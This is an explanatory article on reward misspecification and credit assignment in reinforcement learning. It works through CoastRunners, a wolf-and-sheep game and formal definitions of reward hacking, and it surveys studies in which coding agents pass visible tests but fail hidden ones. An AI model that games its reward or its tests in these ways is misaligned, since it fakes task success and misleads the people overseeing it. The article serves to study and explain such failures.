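# Reward misspecification and credit assignment in game-playing agents

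## How game agents learn from reward, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. Games suit this method because most already keep score and a computer can play them repeatedly. But sometimes the trained agent plays in a way no sensible person would. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a racing boat circles a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finishes the course. In ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a wolf runs into a boulder instead of hunting sheep. The boat earned points by circling, but it is harder to see what the wolf gained from hitting the boulder, so the two failures may not have the same cause.

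### A small game and its vocabulary

A very small game is enough to introduce the necessary vocabulary. The game takes place in a corridor of five squares. The agent starts in the middle square, a key is in the leftmost square, and a locked door is in the rightmost. On each move the agent steps left or right. It picks up the key by reaching it and opens the door by arriving there with the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and every other move gives 0. The quickest win takes six moves, two to the left and four to the right. The game is a smaller version of the key-to-door task, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses as a standard example of a delayed reward.

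The *state* is the agent's situation, including anything about the past that still matters for the future. Here it consists of the agent's square and whether the agent holds the key, because reaching the door with the key leads to a different result than reaching it without. An *action* is a choice the agent can make, in this case left or right. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually expressed as probabilities. The *intended policy* is the one the designers wanted, which is to fetch the key and then open the door.

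The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step and learns from. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not their own ideas of how to achieve it. In chess, that means giving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If the designer also rewards captures, the agent may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

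An agent that cared only about the next reward would never walk left for the key. What it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards weighted by a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. Rₜ₊₁ counts in full, and a reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the quickest route through the corridor gives a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, from the starting square.

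The *value function*, or *critic*, is the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from a situation. Values depend on the policy, so the starting square is worth 0.59 to an agent that goes straight for the key and then the door, but 0 to one that always steps right.

### Learning from estimates and learning from outcomes

The agent does not have these values at the outset and must estimate them from play. The plainest approach, which goes by the name of Monte Carlo, is to wait for the end of the game and then move each estimate toward the return that actually followed. *Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. After every step it combines the reward that has just arrived with the estimate for the new state, and moves the old estimate part of the way toward that sum:

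V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

V(Sₜ) is the current estimate for the state at step t, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The quantity in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the old estimate implied. Sutton and Barto illustrate temporal-difference learning with a drive home from work. A commuter who expected a 30-minute trip has spent 25 minutes in a traffic jam and now expects 25 more. A temporal-difference learner immediately shifts the original estimate of 30 minutes toward 50, while a Monte Carlo learner has to reach home before revising it.

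The drawback of this method is that each win carries information about the reward back only one step. Suppose that in the corridor every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the agent wins repeatedly by the quickest route. The first win changes only the estimate for standing next to the door with the key, which rises from 0 to 0.5. The second win raises it to 0.75 and raises the estimate for the square before it to 0.225. The estimate for the starting position doesn't change until the sixth win. This would be far too slow in a game thousands of steps long, so practical methods pass errors back over many steps at once.

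Even so, learning from estimates often works better than waiting for the final outcome. On a five-state random walk, averaged over 100 runs, Sutton and Barto found that temporal-difference estimates were consistently closer to the true values than Monte Carlo estimates, although they add that nobody has proved that temporal-difference methods learn faster in general. Monte Carlo methods also have trouble with games that might never end, because they update only after a game is over. If the current policy leaves the agent stuck in one place, the agent stops learning.

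An agent can turn its estimates into play by learning a value for each action in each state, usually picking the action with the highest value, and occasionally picking one at random to keep exploring. How it plays depends on its learning method as well as its reward. Sutton and Barto ran two temporal-difference methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, with the same rewards on the same grid, which had a cliff along one side. The agent lost 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall, and one move in ten was random. Q-learning bases its updates on the best next action, and it learned the shortest path, right along the edge, where random moves sometimes sent it over. Sarsa bases its updates on the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, and it learned a longer, safer path and scored better during training.

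*Policy gradient* methods work on the policy directly. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ (theta) outputs a probability for each action. After a game, the update makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it:

θ ← θ + αGₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

Here π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ) is the probability the policy gave to action Aₜ in state Sₜ, and the term beginning with ∇ is the direction of change in the parameters θ that raises that probability fastest. If the agent moves back and forth in the corridor before it wins a game, the rule makes those wasted moves more likely too. It separates useful moves from useless ones only on average, over many games.

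Subtracting the critic's estimate V(Sₜ) from the return helps a good deal. An action then becomes more likely only if it led to a higher return than the agent normally gets from that state, and less likely if it led to a lower one. If the critic's estimates also replace the part of the return that has not yet arrived, the method is called *actor–critic*, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic.

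### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

One reason to discount is to keep the total reward finite. In a game that never ends, a reward of 1 on every step would add up to infinity without discounting, but with γ below 1 it adds up to 1/(1−γ). This number is also called the *effective horizon*, because it is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count for much. When γ is close to 1, a reward that many steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

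The *half-life*, a stricter measure, is the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Solving γʰ = ½ for h gives ln 2/(−ln γ), which is about 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is close to 1.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
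| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 2,310 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Discount factors (γ) of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9997 give very different half-lives in steps, and the half-life in seconds also depends on how long each step lasts. OpenAI (2018) reported a half-life of five minutes for its agents in the team game Dota 2, with γ = 0.9997. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the agents observe every fourth frame, so the half-life of 2,310 steps lasts about 308 seconds. With the same γ, an agent that made one decision per second would have a half-life of more than 38 minutes.

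Changing γ can also change which policy is best, even if the reward function stays the same. Suppose that reaching the corridor's door without the key now gives a reward of 0.7 and ends the game. The agent can collect this reward in two moves, while opening the door gives a larger reward but takes longer. With γ = 0.9, the smaller reward is worth 0.63 from the starting square and opening the door is worth only 0.59, so the best policy is to skip the key. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.69 and 0.95, so the best policy is to fetch the key. The switch occurs at a γ of about 0.915.

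Setting the discount factor γ to 1 can remove an agent's incentive to finish quickly. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot in a maze gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. It shows no improvement because every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Subtracting 1 point per step or setting γ below 1 would give the robot a reason to hurry.

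The other difficulty is noise, because the further ahead the return reaches, the more it depends on luck and on the agent's other actions. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats the goal as the undiscounted total reward and γ as a setting of the learning algorithm. Discounting makes the learning signal steadier but somewhat less accurate about that total. This does little harm if the effects of an action die away within about 1/(1−γ) steps. This view fits most games, where designers care about the final score and not about how early the points are scored.

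### Credit assignment and the parameter λ

*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or penalty. Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They trace it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961, and separate two reasons why an outcome may come late. The first is that success needs further actions. For example, a key is useless until the agent carries it to the door. The second is that the agent has already taken the decisive action but the result takes time to arrive, so what the agent does in between makes little difference.

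Most methods rely on a rule of thumb that gives the most credit to actions taken shortly before a reward. When the decisive action came early, this rule strengthens the wrong moves. A blog post, *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (2022), gives the example of a student who has a quiz every Friday. The payoff of studying is Friday's mark, but a learner that adds up all the week's rewards also credits studying with a good dinner on Thursday. Discounting reduces noise from distant rewards by using closeness in time as a substitute for cause. This works in games of quick reaction such as Space Invaders, but works badly when there is a long delay filled with unrelated rewards. The post reports no experiment, but the point follows from the return formula, in which discounting shrinks the relevant reward, Friday's mark, more than the irrelevant one, Thursday's dinner.

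A better question than "what reward followed?" is "how much better was this action than the usual one?". The *advantage* of an action is the return to expect after taking it minus the value of the state. Agents have to estimate it, and Schulman and colleagues proposed a way of doing so, *generalized advantage estimation*. Write δₜ for the temporal-difference error at step t, the bracketed quantity in the update rule for V. The estimate adds up the errors from step t onward, with shrinking weights:

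Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The new parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first error counts, so the assessment of an action depends on the next reward and the critic's estimate for the next state. If that estimate is wrong, the assessment is wrong in the same way every time, which is called *bias*. At λ = 1 the critic's later estimates cancel out, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(Sₜ). An inaccurate critic no longer biases the learning, but the assessment now has high *variance*, because it changes from game to game with every later chance event. Values in between give some bias and some variance.

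Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than variance. Playing more games averages variance away, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy no matter how many games the agent plays. They also explain that a γ below 1 biases learning about the undiscounted total however accurate the critic is, while a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments, the best results for balancing a pole on a cart came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. These are control tasks with frequent rewards, so the figures are only a starting point for long games.

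Because γ and λ are multiplied together, the sum of errors reaches only about 1/(1−γλ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is 17 steps, though the effective horizon is 100. Raising γ to 0.9997 extends the effective horizon to 3,333 steps but the reach of the sum to only 20. Credit for anything further ahead depends on the critic's estimates, which is no loss if the critic is accurate. For example, if the corridor agent fetches the key in some games but not in others, an accurate critic's estimated return jumps when the agent picks up the key, so the error credits that move immediately, four moves before the door opens. An untrained critic's estimate doesn't jump, so the walk to the left gets no credit.

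### Five causes of odd play

If an agent trained on the corridor game walks straight to the locked door without the key, at least five different faults could be the cause. Watching the agent won't show which one it is, so the designers need tests that change one thing at a time. The right fix depends on the fault. For example, a new reward won't help an agent that has never come across the key.

A reward is *misspecified* if unintended play scores at least as well as the intended policy. If the designers had added 0.2 for every move that ends at the door, to draw the agent there, standing at the locked door for a 100-move game would earn 19.8 points and opening it by the quickest route only 1.2. Adding rewards to guide learning before the final outcome is called *reward shaping*, and DeepMind (2020) warns that these rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". Potential-based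 shaping gives each state a number Φ (phi) and rewards each move with γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). An agent that moves to a promising state and back loses what it gained, and standing still earns nothing.

An *unsuitable discount factor* gives the wrong weight to early or late outcomes, even though the reward ranks them correctly. The agent that takes the 0.7 consolation prize at γ = 0.9 has this fault. Comparing the undiscounted point totals of the agent's policy and the intended one over a whole game distinguishes this fault from a misspecified reward. If the intended policy scores more points and falls behind only after discounting, the problem is γ.

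In *faulty credit assignment*, the agent has reached the good outcome, but training credits the wrong actions. The corridor agent may have opened the door many times, but the updates strengthened its last steps to the right instead of the walk to the left that made them worthwhile. Pignatelli and colleagues cite studies in which several common algorithms had difficulty learning from a few isolated successes, but improved when training replayed them more often.

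An *exploration failure* means that the agent never tries the good behaviour often enough to learn from it. An agent that finds the consolation prize early may keep returning for it and never walk left. Random play is unlikely to fix this in longer games. If the corridor game stopped after six moves, random play would open the door in one game out of 64. If the shortest route and the limit were both forty moves, it would do so about once in a trillion games. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish exploration, which has to find successes and keep supplying them, from credit assignment, which has to learn from them. They say it is an open question how many successes a method needs before a failure to learn counts as a credit assignment failure instead of an exploration failure, so the border is blurred in practice.

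*Overfitting* occurs when an agent succeeds on the training levels or opponents but fails on new ones. If the key had always lain between the start and the door during training, the agent would have learned to walk right, and it would still walk right when a new level put the key on the left. In *goal misgeneralization*, a related failure, the agent stays skilful in new situations but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. An overfitted agent might navigate an unfamiliar corridor badly, while one with a misgeneralized goal would cross it expertly, avoiding every obstacle, but reach the door without the key.

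## CoastRunners: a racing boat that circles for points

CoastRunners is a browser game in which boats race along a course. Most players think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. In 2016 OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent on the score, assuming a high score would mean a good race.

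The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a wide circle and timed its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still about 20 per cent higher than that of human players and, according to OpenAI, higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally. Circling earned more points even without discounting, so the problem was a misspecified reward rather than the discount factor.

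Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that the scoring rule was only part of the problem, and that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. Points for items along a path encourage an agent to follow the path, but if the items come back, the agent can stay in one place and keep collecting them. The paper also describes a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. One faction's shields recharge, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

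### Why a longer horizon favours the loop

OpenAI's post doesn't give the boat's discount factor or its points per circle, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that circling earns L points every 50 steps, starting now. Its return is

L + γ⁵⁰L + γ¹⁰⁰L + … = L/(1−γ⁵⁰)

Suppose also that the race course has ten groups of targets, 50 steps apart and worth 1.2L each, and that the race ends at step 500. Racing yields more reward than circling, but only until then. The last column of the table adds a bonus of 50L for crossing the finish line.

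| γ | Circling for ever | Racing | Racing with a finishing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5L | 3.0L | 3.3L |
| 0.999 | 20.5L | 9.7L | 40.0L |
| 0.9999 | 200.5L | 11.7L | 59.3L |

Without the bonus, an agent with γ = 0.99 does best by racing, because it gives almost no weight to anything after the race. Above a γ of about 0.9964, circling earns a higher return. A designer who saw the boat ignore a distant finish line might well raise γ to lengthen the agent's horizon, which here would make the fault worse.

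The bonus helps at γ = 0.999 but is too small at 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the return from circling grows without limit, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every discount factor. A time limit would cap that return, but an agent that didn't discount could still circle until it had just enough time left to finish.

### Extra rewards that cannot create a loop

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. This description treats finishing as the real objective and the targets as hints along the way. Potential-based shaping is a safe way to give such hints, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved long before the boat. Where Φ is the potential of a state, the extra reward for a move from state s to state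 s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting them in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms approaches 0 as T grows. In a game that ends, the designer removes it by setting Φ to 0 in the final state. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the game started. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

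The target rewards in CoastRunners cannot be potential-based. In the example above, a boat that circles forever collects L/(1−γ⁵⁰), while a boat that starts from the same point in the lagoon and drifts without hitting anything collects 0. A potential-based reward would give both boats the same total.

A potential based on progress, such as the distance covered along the course, would meet the condition. A full circle in the lagoon would return the boat to the same distance, so the potential would add nothing to its reward, or slightly less with discounting. But the designers would also have to remove the points for targets and add a reward for finishing. If they only added the potential to the existing score, circling would remain the best policy, because the theorem implies that adding a potential doesn't change the ranking of policies, even when that ranking is bad.

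Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows more about the particular game may still be able to make such a change safely.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university slides on the theorem, gives an example of an unsafe hint. A bicycle has to reach a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point for every move. A designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal but subtracts nothing extra for moves away from it. One move forward and one back now earn 1 point in total, so without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did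 not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The theorem allows any potential, but some help more than others. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent then has very little left to learn. Designers don't know these values in advance, so they use estimates such as the distance to the goal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial action values. Shaping of this kind gives the agent a head start without changing which policy is best.

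### Rewarding the means as well as the end

The same values can do serious harm if the designer gives them as rewards on every visit to a state instead of rewarding the difference between two states' values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state that gives no reward, passes through a stepping stone where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal that gives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state, where it must wait a long time. At the stepping stone, it can stay or move on.

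Suppose M is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A round trip takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives 1 point for the stepping stone, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this reward, a round trip earns 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The best policy is then to stay there forever, which loses 1 point per step under the true reward, the worst possible result in this environment.

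Marklund and colleagues prove that if the designer's reward mistakenly mixes in any fixed share of the states' values, however small, the agent ends up with this worst result once the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect two of its features to cause trouble elsewhere: the agent can reach the state that matters only rarely, and it can return any number of times to a state that leads there but is worth little in itself.

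CoastRunners, which they cite as a well-known case, has both features. A boat can finish a race only once, while the targets reappear. They also discuss an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward learned from human feedback. The agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

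### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Researchers often call this kind of failure *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which the agent learns from, with the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

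J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In CoastRunners, π is racing and π′ is circling. Switching from racing to circling raises the score and lowers the number of finished races.

The paper illustrates the definition with a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen but is unhackable, because no choice of rooms can score higher on it while being worse for the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

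That example assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them treats all policies alike. This is because expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these weights will raise one sum and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

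By this standard, a potential-based shaping reward is safe because it leaves the order of policies unchanged, but almost every simplified reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward often won't lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition counts complicated policies that an agent is very unlikely to discover.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative definition that uses ordinary behavior, such as typical human driving, as a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. For CoastRunners, the obvious base policy is the play of human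 racers. People who hit more targets probably also generally get further along the course, and a boat that only circles finishes fewer races than they do. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but it needs a sensible base policy, which a new game may not have.

### Do more capable agents exploit bad rewards more?

Neither definition covers how likely an agent is to find an exploit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to study this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks,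 but also through longer training, finer control and better observations.

More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto a busy highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

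A faulty reward didn't always cause harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true score rose too. But a high correlation between the two rewards didn't guarantee safety, since they were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some in which hacking occurred.

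Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless designers took countermeasures. Later results, mostly from language models, are mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents, almost all models passed the tests they could see, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same program. Stronger models had a smaller gap, but it was never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but even with an improved reward and clean data, a model with 32 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is closer to what Pan and colleagues expected, because hacking in its coding tasks appeared only above a certain model size.

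These results may be compatible, because greater capability helps an agent with both the intended task and the exploit, and the effect could depend on which is harder. In the traffic task, only the larger networks found the exploit. In the coding tests, the hard part was writing a program that really worked, and weaker models failed to do so while still passing the visible tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) fits this explanation, since hacking became more common as tasks became harder across most of its models and text-based games.

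### Did the boat maximise its score or fall into a habit?

Researchers agree that the CoastRunners score was a poor measure of racing but disagree about how training led to the circling. One explanation is that the boat circled because circling earned the most points. Dharna and colleagues say that the algorithm was simply trying to maximise its score, and Krakovna and colleagues say that circling had become the optimal policy.

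Others object that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever the agent has just done, not a goal the agent pursues. On their account, the boat happened to spin round in the lagoon early in training, hit some targets and became more likely to spin again. The more it circled, the less it saw of the rest of the course, so racing was rarely reinforced. This is possible under the policy gradient rule, under which the agent learns only from actions it has taken.

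Defenders of the first view reply that training should eliminate a habit that reduces reward. If finishing earned a large reward, a boat that circled first would receive it later than one that went straight to the finish, so training would favour shorter and shorter detours until they disappeared. But this works only if the boat sometimes tries a shorter detour and reaches the finish. If it never leaves the lagoon, there is no better behaviour for training to reinforce.

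The original experiment doesn't establish which of the two accounts is right. OpenAI's comparison shows that circling outscored normal racing, which is consistent with both, but it doesn't show that circling was the best possible policy. The post also has no training curves to show whether the boat ever raced well before it began circling in the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues point out that known cases of reward hacking are not always optimal even under the faulty reward, because reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that is merely good enough.

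A much simpler version of the game, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), provides better evidence. A boat races around a square track of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. It gets 3 points for entering an arrow square in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point for every move. A lap takes eight moves and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Moving back and forth over one arrow for eight moves also earns 4 points. Both policies receive rewards of 2 and −1 in the same alternating order, so they have the same return at any discount factor.

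The two policies earn the same return, so maximizing return doesn't favor either one. Yet *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which uses the same track, reports that an agent trained on this reward alone discovers the back-and-forth trick. This is probably because the trick is easier to learn, since the boat has to learn the right move in only two squares instead of eight. So the learning process can determine which of two policies with equal return an agent adopts. But this doesn't show that the boat would keep using the trick if racing earned more reward.

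To test that, researchers would have to separate the highest-scoring policy from the one the boat learned first. They could start some boats with a policy that circles and others with a policy that finishes the race, learned from human demonstrations. They would then continue training each group under two scoring rules, the original and a new one that makes finishing worth more than circling at the agent's discount factor. If training maximises the score, the boats' final behaviour should depend on the scoring rule, not their starting policy. If boats tend to keep the behaviour they learned first, circling boats should keep circling under the new rule, and finishing boats should keep finishing under the old one.

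A boat might also keep circling because it never came across the new reward. The researchers could check this by starting some of its games close to the finish line, and by repeating the experiment with more random actions. If the boats stop circling, designers can correct the score and carry on training. If they don't, designers will also have to make the boat explore more or train it again from the beginning.

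## The wolf and sheep game: wolves that run into a boulder

The CoastRunners boat circled because circling earned more points than racing. In a wolf and sheep game that went viral in China in March 2021, hunting well earned far more than anything else, yet the wolf learned to kill itself. The designers gave the wolf 10 points for catching a sheep. They took away 1 point for running into a boulder and 0.1 points for every second without a catch. Running into a boulder also killed the wolf, which stopped the time penalty.

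ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, tells the story from an article in the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (AI Era). The designers trained the wolf for 20,000 iterations, and it got worse and worse at catching sheep. It had learned that it lost fewer points by hitting the boulder than by chasing a sheep and failing to catch it. According to this account, the designers then trained the wolf for longer and it learned to hunt. An earlier issue of the newsletter, *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality*, leaves out this ending and reports only that the wolf killed itself because this "somehow gave more points than not catching any sheep".

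Many people on the social network Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf. One wrote that it showed why so many young people no longer want to work hard. Another compared running into the boulder to *tangping*, or "lying flat", the choice to stop working overtime and drop out of the competition.

### When dying scores better than hunting

A few assumptions make the arithmetic simple. There is one wolf and one sheep, the wolf can reach the boulder at once, and there is no discounting. A chase lasts T seconds whether or not it succeeds, and then the game ends. If the wolf catches the sheep with probability p, a chase earns 10p − 0.1T points on average and the boulder earns −1. The chase is better if

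10p − 0.1T > −1, which means p > 0.01T − 0.1

A chase of less than 10 seconds is better than running into the boulder, even with no chance of a catch. For a 20-second chase to be better, the probability of a catch, p, must exceed 0.1, and for a 60-second chase it must exceed 0.5. Beyond 110 seconds, even a certain catch is worse than the boulder.

The best choice therefore depends on how well the wolf already hunts. A beginner that succeeds in 5 per cent of its 60-second chases averages −5.5 points per chase, so it scores higher by dying. Hunting is the better choice for a skilled wolf that succeeds in 90 per cent of such chases and averages 3 points.

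Assuming that every chase lasts its full length makes hunting look slightly worse than it is, because a wolf that catches the sheep early stops losing points. If the wolf has the same chance of a catch in every second and the game ends with a catch, the required probability falls to about 0.09 for a 20-second limit and 0.38 for a 60-second limit. A beginner with a 5 per cent chance of catching the sheep still scores better on average by running into the boulder.

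### How the discount factor turns dying into idling

Now suppose that the wolf discounts by γ each second. If it waits for ever without catching anything, it loses

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 1 point, the same as the boulder's penalty. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 10 points. A wolf that can't catch sheep therefore scores best by dying at once if γ is above 0.9 and by staying alive if γ is below it. Waiting for a while and then dying is never the best choice, because its total penalty always lies between the penalties for dying at once and waiting forever.

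The table compares these two options with a hunt that is certain to succeed in the thirtieth second.

| γ per second | Boulder at once | Waiting for ever | Certain catch in the 30th second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.49 |
| 0.95 | −1 | −2.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | −1 | −10.00 | 4.87 |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 would stop an unskilled wolf from killing itself, but would leave it little reason to hunt. At γ = 0.8, even a certain catch is worth only about 0.02 points more than waiting forever. If moving also risked hitting the boulder, the wolf might well learn to stand still. Its behaviour would then have changed from suicide to idling, even though the reward stayed the same.

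The number of decisions per second matters too. If the wolf made ten decisions a second, it would lose 0.01 points with each. With a γ of 0.99 per decision, it would lose a discounted total of 0.01/(1−0.99) by waiting for ever, which is again 1 point. So at 0.99, a common setting, dying and idling would be equally good for this wolf. At twenty decisions a second, idling would be better with the same setting. ChinAI's account gives neither the wolf's discount factor nor its decision rate.

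### How a beginner gets stuck

It isn't obvious why a wolf that could learn to hunt would settle for the boulder. A simple model helps to explain it. Suppose that the wolf chases the sheep with probability q and otherwise runs into the boulder, and that its 60-second chases succeed with probability p. Without discounting, its expected return is

J = −1 + q(10p − 5)

Training can improve this return by changing q, p or both. J changes with q at a rate of 10p − 5. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so training makes the wolf chase less. J changes with p at a rate of 10q, so the less the wolf chases, the less it gains from hunting better. At q = 0 it gains nothing. Running into the boulder is then a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists.

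Whether the wolf ends up at the boulder depends on the starting values of q and p and on how fast it learns. If training changes q and p in proportion to those two rates, q² − (0.5 − p)² stays constant, so an unskilled wolf learns to hunt only if q is greater than 0.5 − p at the start. For example, a wolf that succeeds in 5 per cent of its chases will just manage to learn to hunt if it begins by chasing half the time, but will end up at the boulder if it begins by chasing 40 per cent of the time.

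Hunting is probably harder to learn than running into a boulder, so p may well change more slowly than q. If p changes less than about a fifth as fast as q, the wolf with 5 per cent success will end up running into the boulder even if it begins by chasing every time. Real training is noisier and changes thousands of parameters at once, but learning to hunt could still compete with learning to give up in the same way.

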